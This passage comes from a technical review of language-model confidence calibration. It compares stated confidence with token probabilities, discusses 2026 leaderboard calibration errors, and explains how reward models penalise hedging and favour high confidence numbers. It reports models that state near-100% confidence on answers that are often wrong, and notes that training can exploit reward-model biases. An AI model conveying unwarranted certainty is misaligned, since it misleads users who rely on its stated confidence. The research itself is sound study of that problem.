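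A better test would recalibrate both the base model and the tuned model on one set of questions, then compare their Brier scores and AUROC on another. Recalibrating only the tuned model compares a corrected model with an uncorrected one.

### Shared temperatures, separate temperatures and failed repairs

Kadavath and colleagues seem to have found a single temperature that works on several unrelated tasks for their RLHF model. This is the strongest support this kind of experiment can give the output-only view. Labels from one task can't supply information about another, so the distortion must have been much the same on both. It would still be worth checking whether the corrected probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the base model's do.

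If each task needs its own temperature, the model may still rank its answers well within each task, but users can't compare its confidence across tasks. A confidence of 0.9 might mean 80% accuracy on history questions and 60% on chemistry. The results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that some models need separate temperatures and others don't. The temperature for Vicuna worked well on ARC-Challenge, while the one for Olmo 2 removed only about an eighth of the calibration error there. Success with separate temperatures is also weaker evidence that information survived, because each task's labels set the level of confidence. Even if a model had the same confidence on every question, a temperature could match that confidence to the model's average accuracy, provided that accuracy was above chance.

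When temperature scaling fails, the result is harder to interpret. The model's accuracy may be below chance, and no temperature can lower its confidence that far. Post-training may have distorted the probabilities in a way that a single temperature can't correct, as when a reward for right answers changes some gaps between log-probabilities more than others. The outputs may have lost information that the hidden states still hold, or the model may have lost it altogether. A more flexible correction of the same outputs can rule out the first two explanations. Only a probe, trained separately on the base model and the tuned model, can help decide between the other two.

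## Stated confidence compared with answer probabilities

When a developer hides a model's answer probabilities, stated confidence is the obvious substitute. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for five preference-trained models: OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat. It concluded that stated confidence is typically better calibrated. All five models are now long out of date, but researchers still cite the result.

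### Ten samples against one number

The researchers used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA. To estimate answer probabilities, they sampled ten guesses per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the ten. For stated confidence, the basic prompt asked for one guess and the probability that it was correct. Other versions asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. They took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident if they first consider alternatives.

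They used the area under the selective-accuracy curve (AUC) to measure how well confidence ranks answers. AUC is the average accuracy as a user accepts the most confident 10% of answers, then the top 20%, and so on. Unlike AUROC, it also depends on the model's overall accuracy, and would equal that accuracy if confidence carried no information. They also fitted a temperature on a fifth of the questions and measured ECE and Brier score on the rest.

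On SciQ, moving from answer probabilities to four guesses with stated probabilities had these effects:

| Model | ECE | ECE after temperature | Brier score after temperature | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.256 → 0.065 | 0.180 → 0.051 | 0.223 → 0.209 | 0.752 → 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 → 0.056 | 0.165 → 0.059 | 0.186 → 0.185 | 0.820 → 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 → 0.151 | 0.149 → 0.057 | 0.195 → 0.226 | 0.786 → 0.667 |
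| Claude 2 | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.176 → 0.052 | 0.237 → 0.216 | 0.762 → 0.711 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 → 0.105 | 0.189 → 0.043 | 0.243 → 0.229 | 0.707 → 0.648 |

ECE fell for every model, usually by more than half, but AUC rose only for gpt-3.5-turbo, and only by 0.011. The stated numbers were therefore closer to the models' accuracy on average but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for Claude 1 they were probably much worse. After temperature scaling, GPT-4's Brier scores were practically the same for stated confidence and answer probabilities, even though the answer probabilities still had almost three times the ECE. This suggests that the answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well.

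Answer probabilities are also at a disadvantage when they are estimated from ten samples. If all ten samples agree, the estimate is exactly 1 and temperature scaling cannot lower it, whereas it can still adjust a stated confidence of 0.95. The results for P(True), which the researchers also estimated from samples, fit this explanation. Temperature scaling barely changed its ECE for gpt-3.5-turbo, from 0.312 to 0.309 on SciQ and from 0.470 to 0.471 on TruthfulQA. It might have corrected much more with actual token probabilities. The researchers tried 20 samples for gpt-3.5-turbo and saw no meaningful improvement, but 20 samples can also all agree.

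The Claude models' default sampling setting also caused part of their apparent overconfidence. It draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 70% of the probability, so a one-token answer with a probability of 0.7 can appear in every sample.

AUC changed more on TruthfulQA. With one guess, GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.462 to 0.622 and gpt-3.5-turbo's from 0.418 to 0.545, though with four guesses gpt-3.5-turbo's rose only to 0.455. A model might repeat a popular misconception in all ten samples but still doubt it when asked, so its stated confidence would contain information that the samples lack. But asking for a probability can also change which answer the model gives, and a rise in accuracy alone would raise AUC. The results tables don't include accuracies, so we can't separate the two explanations.

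The results for Llama-2-70B-Chat, the only open model, were weaker. On TriviaQA, asking for one guess and its probability cut ECE from 0.151 to 0.071, but AUC fell from 0.865 to 0.793 and the Brier score after temperature scaling rose from 0.156 to 0.186. The probabilities estimated from samples were therefore better for deciding which answers to check. The researchers also compared this model's answer probabilities with its base model's and found that RLHF generally worsened both ECE and AUC. This is some evidence that preference training harms ranking as well as calibration, though accuracy again affects AUC.

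Small changes to the prompt also affected calibration. On SciQ, gpt-3.5-turbo had an ECE of 0.234 when it gave its answer and confidence in one reply, and 0.340 when it gave its confidence in a separate turn.

### Overconfidence on reasoning tasks

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reported much worse results for stated confidence. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 70B on eight datasets, including arithmetic, counting objects and professional law. With a plain request for an answer and a confidence, average ECE ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4 to 0.52 for GPT-3. AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, so even GPT-4's stated confidence was not much better than chance at separating correct answers from errors. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

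One of their results is a real example of Model A. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it got 93.6% of the answers right and stated 100% confidence in all of them. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence couldn't be used to identify the 6.4% of answers that were wrong, because it was the same for every answer.

They then measured how often five samples agreed, which is nearly the same measurement as Tian and colleagues' answer probability. For GPT-3.5, they compared it with two kinds of stated confidence on five datasets:

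| Reading | Average ECE | Average AUROC | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated after step-by-step reasoning | 0.250 | 0.564 | 0.548 |
| Stated for several guesses | 0.178 | 0.652 | 0.585 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.187 | 0.730 | 0.927 |

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, asking for several guesses gave an ECE as low as sampling did, or lower. Xiong and colleagues also reported AUROC, on which sampling was clearly better. Sampling did best on arithmetic, probably because faulty reasoning tends to produce a different number each time, while correct reasoning produces the same one. On law questions, where a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one, agreement among samples reached an AUROC of only 0.656.

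Stated confidence still seems to add some information to agreement among samples. In a test with GPT-4, the researchers weighted each of the five samples by the confidence the model had stated for it. This raised AUROC on five of six datasets, but on GSM8K AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.410, so the average did not improve.

### Rare questions

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024), Ni, Bi and colleagues concluded that token probabilities are a better guide than stated confidence to whether an answer is correct, especially on less common questions. They asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and two versions of GPT-3.5 to answer a question and add "certain" or "uncertain". They converted the token probabilities into the same two verdicts by averaging the log-probability over the answer's tokens and fitting a cut-off to the known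 answers for a fifth of the questions. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the probability verdict was correct for 66% to 73% of answers and the stated verdict for 45% to 63%.

Much of that lead comes from using labels to fit the cut-off. Only 30% of Llama's answers were right, so calling every answer uncertain would have been correct 70% of the time. The fitted cut-off was correct 73% of the time.

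The same problem affects the result on less common questions. Ni and colleagues asked for the parents of celebrities, and then for a child of each parent. Models do much worse on the second question because text rarely states the fact in that direction. The two GPT-3.5 models got 55% and 58% of the parents right but only 15% and 13% of the children. The fitted cut-offs classified 86% and 93% of the answers about children as uncertain, and these classifications were correct 86% and 88% of the time. Labelling every answer uncertain would have been correct 85% and 87% of the time.

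AUROC avoids this problem because a verdict doesn't score higher for matching the overall failure rate. We can calculate AUROC for stated confidence from the published shares of right and wrong answers in each category. For token probability, we can estimate it from the published rank correlation (a measure of how well two orderings match) with correctness.

| AUROC | Parents | Children |
|---|---|---|
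| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, stated | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, token probability | about 0.76 | about 0.83 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, stated | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, token probability | about 0.84 | about 0.86 |

Token probability outperforms stated confidence throughout, but its advantage shrinks on the rarer questions, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Stated confidence appears to work best when a model has learned almost nothing about the answer. It is much less useful for distinguishing facts the model has learned well from facts it has learned only partly.

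### Whether the two agree with each other

In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) measured the correlation between answer probability and stated confidence. They gave several models multiple-choice questions, recorded the probability of the chosen letter, and then asked the model how certain the answer was on a six-step scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". The second prompt attributed the answer to "a language model" to avoid any bias a model has towards its own answers.

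Across five datasets, the rank correlation between stated confidence and answer probability was close to zero for text-davinci-001, an early GPT-3 model, and between 0.13 and 0.19 for its successor, text-davinci-002. It was 0.25 to 0.40 for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and 0.35 to 0.47 for GPT-4. If preference training weakened this correlation, one would expect it to fall across these models rather than rise. But the models also differ in ability and in other training, and text-davinci-001 may simply have been bad at the rating task. Two small open models also had near-zero correlations, but these mean little because the models so often failed to choose a phrase from the scale.

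A high correlation between stated confidence and answer probability wouldn't make either accurate, since both could be high for the same wrong answers. The correlation also depended on the prompt's wording. For text-davinci-003, moving from a numerical scale to the full prompt raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.40 on CommonsenseQA but lowered it from 0.37 to 0.26 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

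Ni and colleagues found similarly weak agreement between stated confidence and token probability on free-form answers, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.38 across individual questions. When they sorted the questions into ten groups by token probability and compared group averages, most correlations rose to between 0.75 and 0.95. The two signals tend to rise together across groups of questions, but neither is a reliable substitute for the other on a single answer.

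### Where one reads the probability

These studies differed in their models, their questions and where they read the answer probabilities. Tian and colleagues sampled from a prompt that asked only for a guess, so the answer probability and the stated confidence could concern different answers. Ni and colleagues read token probabilities in a prompt that also asked for "certain" or "uncertain". *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tests how much it matters where the probabilities are read. It covers five open instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters on four datasets, for a total of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

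The researchers used Tian and colleagues' prompt to ask each model for one guess and its probability. They then kept the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and computed the probability the model assigned to that answer after different texts. One text was only the question followed by "Answer:", and another was the full prompt that had produced the answer.

| Reading | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
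|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability in the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has a clearly higher AUROC than the first kind of token probability and a lower AUROC than the second. Changing the prompt shifted the AUROC gap between stated confidence and token probability by 0.189 on average, more than the original average gap of 0.145. The better signal changed in eight of the 20 combinations, even counting only cases where the statistical intervals left little doubt.

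The two token readings have the same average ECE, but the one taken after the bare question was usually too low (mean probability 0.149), while the one taken in the original prompt was too high in all 20 combinations (mean 0.732). Token probability therefore does better on ECE with the bare question when a model is often wrong, and usually does better with the original prompt when the model is more often right.

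Most of the shift came from the instruction to give only a short guess, which raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.549 to 0.722. Also asking for a probability made almost no difference to the ranking. The instruction probably helps because a chat model given a bare question tends to reply in a full sentence. The probability of a two-word answer then depends mainly on how likely the model is to answer in that style, and only slightly on whether the answer is right.

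The shift also appeared in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, where the original prompt improved the ranking in only nine of 20 combinations. However, some base models failed to follow the requested format so often that the researchers had to discard most of their answers. With multiple-choice questions, where the reply is a letter either way, the shift nearly vanished for four of the five models. Most before-and-after comparisons in this field use multiple choice, so they are less exposed to this problem than comparisons of stated and token confidence on free answers.

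The original prompt is the relevant one for getting a model to flag its own doubtful answers, because that is the context the model is working in. With that prompt, token probability ranked answers somewhat better than stated confidence did. This is the fairest comparison of the two so far, but it covers short factual answers from fairly small open models that did not reason before answering.

### Models of 2026

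For current closed models, the most regular measurements of stated confidence come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the exam, uses each model's own stated confidence to compute a root-mean-square calibration error:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

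Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. As with ECE, a model that stated 100% on every question would have an error equal to its share of wrong answers. The table sets that value beside Scale AI's figures for 1 May 2026, as the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* gives them:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
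|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

All six models were badly overconfident. Gemini was the most accurate, but its calibration error was nearly as high as it would have been if the model had stated complete certainty in every answer. GPT-5.4 Pro was the best calibrated, with an error about two thirds of that level.

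Calibration has improved less than the drop in raw error would imply. An earlier copy of *Humanity's Last Exam* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro an error of 49 and an accuracy of 31.6% on 18 February 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro's error was 11 points lower, but it also answered many more questions correctly. As a share of the error each model would have had if it were completely certain of every answer, the error fell only from 72% to 68%. The error of Anthropic's models rose from 46 (Claude Opus 4.6) to 47 (Opus 4.7), while accuracy rose slightly.

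Some of the measured overconfidence may come from wrong reference answers in the exam. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the reference answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's makers partly replicated the finding. A model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the reference answer is wrong. The leaderboard also doesn't report AUROC or answer probabilities, so a model with a calibration error of 47 might still have other signals that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Here too, it is unknown how much of the error is due to post-training.

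Many current models reason at length before they answer, but it is unclear how much this helps. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts did not noticeably improve the calibration of gpt-3.5-turbo's stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues saw ECE fall with such prompts, but mainly because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence, which stayed between 80% and 100%. Models trained to reason may behave differently. *Reasoning models better express their confidence*, a 2025 paper by Yoon and colleagues, concludes that their stated confidence is better calibrated. However, according to the review of earlier work in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, neither that study nor a related one by Zeng and colleagues also measured token confidence. They therefore can't show whether reasoning closes the gap between stated confidence and answer probabilities. The February figure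 for Claude Opus 4.6 came from its reasoning mode, so reasoning doesn't prevent severe overconfidence on very hard questions.

### Why the two come apart

Rounding accounts for some of the difference. If a model writes "95%" both for answers that are right 97% of the time and for answers that are right 93% of the time, its stated confidence doesn't distinguish the two groups. The most information is lost when nearly all the stated values are at the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters, asked simply for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. The entropy of their logits separates right answers from wrong ones much better. If a model states the top value for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and one lower value for the rest, the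 AUROC of its stated confidence is only 0.575, even if the model has other information that separates right from wrong answers with the same stated value.

Stated confidence is not just a rounded token probability. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, the rank correlation between stated confidence and token probability was at most 0.38. If the models had said "uncertain" whenever the token probability was below some fixed level, the correlation would have been between 0.68 and 0.87, given how often they used the word. So the models either drew on other information when they chose the word, or chose it partly at random.

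Models probably also imitate human writing when they state their confidence. Xiong and colleagues point out that people also favour multiples of five and high percentages, and that earlier research found the same pattern in training text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which adding expressions of high certainty to a prompt made models less accurate. According to the survey, this suggests that stated confidence copies the language of the training text and does not truly reflect uncertainty.

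Pretraining theory gives this explanation some support. Log loss rewards the model for predicting how often writers put "90%" in a phrase such as "I'm 90% sure". Those writers may not be right 90% of the time, so pretraining could work perfectly and still leave stated confidence badly calibrated.

The model may also compute its stated confidence separately, after it has produced the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) provides some evidence for this from experiments that altered hidden states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that the hidden states just after the answer explain variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. A later judgment could in principle be better than the answer probability, because the model can take the finished answer into account.

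Stated confidence seems to depend mostly on whether an answer looks plausible. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tested this by inserting answers into the model's reply and letting it write only the probability. Answers taken from unrelated questions got an average confidence of 0.18, so the ratings did depend on the answer. But a correct reference answer scored only 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. On TriviaQA, the usual form of a correct answer scored 0.114 higher than an equally correct alternative form. In the alternative form, the correct answer scored slightly below the wrong one. These results fit the no-single-quantity view, but they also fit the output-only view if the hidden states contain better information that the stated confidence doesn't reflect.

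Rounding and imitation should affect base models too, so neither explains why stated confidence rose after tuning in Proskurina and colleagues' comparisons. Something in post-training must make models state higher numbers.

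## How reward models come to favour confident answers

Preference training reinforces wording that the reward model scores highly, so reward models that score confident answers too highly could explain why tuned models state higher confidence. The bias might start with the raters. If they tend to reject hedged answers, a reward model trained on their choices learns to score hedged answers lower, and the language model then learns to hedge less.

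Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for evidence at each of these steps. They first gave 284 MMLU questions to nine 2023 models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. With the usual prompt, only 5% of the answers contained a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. With prompts meant to draw out such phrases, 20% of the answers expressed certainty ("I'm certain it's...") and 14% hedged ("I think it's..."). The answers that expressed certainty were right more often than the hedged ones (53% against 32%), but nearly half of the confident answers were still wrong.

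This tilt towards certainty seems to appear during preference training. The researchers compared three GPT-3 models: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF. The first two hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF model did the opposite. Meta's Llama 2 chat models showed the same reversal from their base versions, although the chat models had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF.

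### What raters reject

To see whether raters favoured confident wording, Zhou and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and hedges in four preference datasets. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the replies that raters chose and 2.95% of those they rejected. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen replies and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged replies 9% less often than plain replies, which had neither kind of phrase, and 8% less often than replies expressing certainty. They also chose plain replies 9% more often than replies expressing certainty. The raters therefore disliked hedging but did not prefer added expressions of certainty.

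Penalising hedged answers is enough to make models sound confident, because people read a plain statement as a confident one. In a second experiment, participants saw difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI assistant's answer, then decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain openings, which expressed neither certainty nor doubt, about 90% of the time, as often as on those that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

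The counts don't prove that raters object to hedging itself. Hedged answers are more often wrong, as the MMLU results show, so a rater who cared only about correctness would also reject more of them. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, judging by its name. Better evidence comes from a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which found that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text, even when the researchers deliberately varied the assertiveness. Missing these errors is different from disliking hedges, but it would have much the same effect on a reward model.

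Hedges are very useful to someone who has to act on an answer. In another version of the capitals game, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero for looking the answer up. When the assistant hedged only its wrong answers, participants soon learned to rely on nearly all of its confident answers and almost none of its hedged ones, and they averaged 97% accuracy over the whole game. But a rater comparing two replies for a dataset loses nothing by choosing a confident answer that turns out to be wrong.

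Confident wrong answers also hurt participants' later performance in this game. The assistant gave one group of 25 participants five such answers in the first 20 questions. Its wording was reliable again for the remaining 30, but the group averaged 86% on them. A group that had instead seen five hedged right answers recovered to 98%.

### How reward models score the same answer

A reward model turns the difference between two replies' scores into a predicted chance that raters prefer the first:

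$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

Zhou and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant reward model trained on the four datasets. The average scores were 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings that expressed certainty, and −1.86 for hedged ones. The formula converts the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings into a 99.7% chance that raters prefer the plain one. The actual raters had split roughly 55 to 45, so the reward model appears to have greatly exaggerated their slight bias.

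However, the test gave the reward model only the opening of each reply, such as "I think it's", with no answer after it. Such fragments are unlike ordinary replies, so their scores may be extreme for that reason alone. The test also can't show how the penalty for hedging compares with the penalty for being wrong.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, made that comparison with complete answers. They tested the same OpenAssistant model, which they call DeBERTa, and four newer ones, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public leaderboard of reward models at the time. Each reward model scored a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The wrong answer always began "The answer is". The right one began either the same way or with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The table shows how often the right answer scored higher, averaged over four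 datasets. (The first column adds the published average drop to the second.)

| Reward model | Right answer direct | Right answer hedged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% |

The hedge lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was already no better than chance on direct answers. With the hedge, even the leaderboard's best model scored the wrong answer above the correct one more than half the time.

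An ideal reward model would at least score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged. On GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B did so for only 0.7% of wrong answers. It also penalised hedging on right answers almost regardless of whether it could identify them. On MMLU, it scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version for 99.7% of the questions where it could identify the right answer and 98.6% of those where it couldn't.

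In one contrary result, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the direct version 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options. It scored the direct version of the right answer higher in 85% of cases where it could identify that answer, but in only 24% of cases where it couldn't. So training on preferences doesn't always produce a blanket penalty for hedging.

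Fein and colleagues could also remove most of the penalty. They averaged the reward model's final hidden states over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1. They then subtracted from each hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ its component along that direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

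After the correction, hedging a right answer lowered its score by at most 1.8 points for any of the five models, while their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models scored the direct version of a right answer higher than the hedged version when they could identify that answer, and usually scored it lower when they couldn't. The original models therefore contained information about their own reliability, but the penalty for hedging outweighed its effect on their scores. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected scores, so it is unclear how much its wording would change. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias in a reward model leads training to exploit other biases instead.

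Using language models as judges in place of human raters doesn't avoid the problem. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested such judges on answers containing phrases that expressed certainty or doubt without changing whether the answer was correct. Most judges marked answers down for either kind of phrase, but more heavily for expressions of doubt.

### Confidence numbers on identical answers

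These tests concern phrases, while most of the calibration results are about numbers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models also favour high numbers. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. They added an instruction asking for a confidence from 0 to 10, and then attached random numbers to the answers: 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. The four conditions were:

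| Condition | The reward model compares | Should score higher |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Preferred answer and rejected answer, without numbers | Preferred answer |
| Reversed | Preferred answer with low confidence and rejected answer with high confidence | Preferred answer |
| Preferred answer twice | The same answer with high and with low confidence | High confidence |
| Rejected answer twice | The same answer with high and with low confidence | Low confidence |

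Without confidence scores, the reward models usually rated the preferred answer higher. In the reversed condition, they favoured the rejected answer much more often. When the two answers were identical, they consistently favoured the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the text was a preferred or a rejected answer. Every reward model tested had this bias to some degree, including models trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward. The bias was weaker without the added instruction.

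Only the last condition isolates a mistake, since high confidence is appropriate for a good answer. Even there, the scoring makes some sense if the reward model can't tell whether an answer is right. If writers who state a confidence of 9 out of 10 are right more often than writers who state 2, the number is evidence about whether the answer is right. It stops being evidence once a language model can raise its reward by writing 9 every time.

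The researchers note that preference datasets generally contain no prompts that ask for a confidence number or replies that give one. The bias must therefore have spread from something else in the data, and the way raters treat hedged phrases is a likely source.

### Two repairs

Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to correct the rewards. The first, PPO-M, continues training the reward model on answers with random numbers attached. If $y_c$ is the preferred answer to a prompt $x$ and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss is

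$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c,\text{high}) - R(x,y_c,\text{low})\bigr) + \log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_r,\text{low}) - R(x,y_r,\text{high})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term is small when high confidence raises the preferred answer's score, and the second is small when high confidence lowers the rejected answer's score. For example, the second term contributes 1.31 to the loss if high confidence adds 1 to the rejected answer's score, but 0.31 if it subtracts 1.

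This loss never compares the preferred answer with the rejected one. When the researchers added the usual loss, which makes that comparison, the language model trained with the resulting rewards was less well calibrated. They also needed no labels of right and wrong answers. The drawback is that the reward model learns to tie confidence to preference, which matches correctness on a mathematics problem but has a vaguer meaning for advice on cleaning a car.

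The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during reinforcement learning. It removes the confidence number from the reply, scores what remains, and adjusts that score:

$$r = r_0 + w\,(r_0 - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $r_0$ is the score without the number, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $w = 2$, the value in the main experiments, and an average of 0.4, the rewards are:

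| Score without the number | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.2 | Confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.48 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | −0.14 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

High confidence raises the reward for a good answer and lowers it for a bad one, as intended, but the rule does not reward calibration. The reward changes with $s$ at a constant rate, so the best choice is full confidence when the expected score is above average and zero confidence when it is below. Suppose right answers score 1.0 and wrong ones 0.1. A model with a chance $p$ of being right has an expected score of $0.1 + 0.9p$, which is above the average of 0.4 whenever $p$ is more than a third. The model would therefore do best to state 100% confidence in an answer with only a 40% chance of being right. A reward based on the Brier score, by contrast, is highest on average when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right.

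In practice, training stopped well before the numbers reached these extremes. Strengthening the adjustment by raising $w$ from 0.5 to 2 improved calibration, lowering ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046. It also slightly lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, from 8.03 to 7.87. Using both repairs together was no better than using one, perhaps because PPO-C removes the numbers that the PPO-M reward model was trained with.

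### What the biased reward did in training

To test the effect on language models, Leng and colleagues ran PPO on 20,480 prompts, starting from supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Ordinary PPO used the original reward model and prompts without confidence requests. A second version used the same reward model but added a confidence request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. PPO-M and PPO-C also included these requests.

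Here are the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered directly. The last column estimates average confidence as accuracy plus ECE, which is exact if the model is overconfident at every level.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 93% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 94% |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | nearly 100% |
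| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 82% |

The researchers write that ordinary PPO harmed calibration compared with supervised fine-tuning, but their results for Llama mostly contradict this. Ordinary PPO lowered Llama's ECE in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered six datasets with and without step-by-step reasoning. When Mistral answered directly, its ECE rose on five of the six datasets, but never by more than 0.017.

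By the same estimate, ordinary PPO probably raised Llama's average stated confidence on direct answers on all six datasets, though by less than two percentage points. Accuracy usually rose by more, so ECE fell. The small rise in confidence helps reconcile the table with the paper's plots of published models, in which confidence is more concentrated at the top of the scale after PPO or DPO. Judging by its name, the published PPO model was trained on about 100,000 prompts, roughly five times as many as in this experiment.

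The large change came when the training prompts asked for confidence and the reward model was still biased. On GSM8K and a set of counting problems, Llama's ECE then exactly equalled its share of wrong answers, and its AUROC was exactly 0.5. It must therefore have stated 10 out of 10 almost every time, which makes it another real case of Model A. The effect was weaker for Mistral, which was trained with a lower learning rate and a stronger KL penalty.

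PPO-M used the same prompts and changed only the reward model, so comparing it with this version gives the best causal evidence in the paper. When the models answered directly, ECE was lower with the corrected reward model on all six datasets for both Llama and Mistral. A reward model's bias towards high confidence scores can therefore make a language model overconfident, and removing the bias reduces that overconfidence.

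Reward models' bias toward confident answers isn't necessarily the main cause of overconfidence in released models. The bias can directly affect stated numbers only if training replies contain them, and outsiders seldom know how often they do. In this experiment, the supervised model already stated about 93% confidence with 72% accuracy, so most of the gap existed before PPO began. The gap may have come from imitating people, or from supervised examples written by another overconfident model. The penalty on hedged phrases could have a broader effect, since such phrases occur in ordinary replies, but Leng and colleagues didn't test it. The evidence for that effect comes mainly from Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models before and after RLHF.

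### Lower numbers or better ones

These results fit the output-only view, which predicts that changing the rewards can change a model's stated confidence without changing the information behind it. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy hardly differed between the four versions of PPO, while average confidence ranged from 82% to nearly 100%. On TruthfulQA, the probabilities of the possible confidence scores showed that the ordinary PPO model favoured 10 and the PPO-M model favoured 9.

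The repairs seem to have lowered the models' stated confidence more than they improved how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. On CommonsenseQA, neither repaired Llama model had a higher AUROC than the supervised model it started from. When Mistral answered directly, correcting the reward model lowered ECE on all six datasets but lowered AUROC on five of them. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C gave Llama the lowest ECE of its five versions, 0.349, but an AUROC of 0.486, slightly worse than chance.

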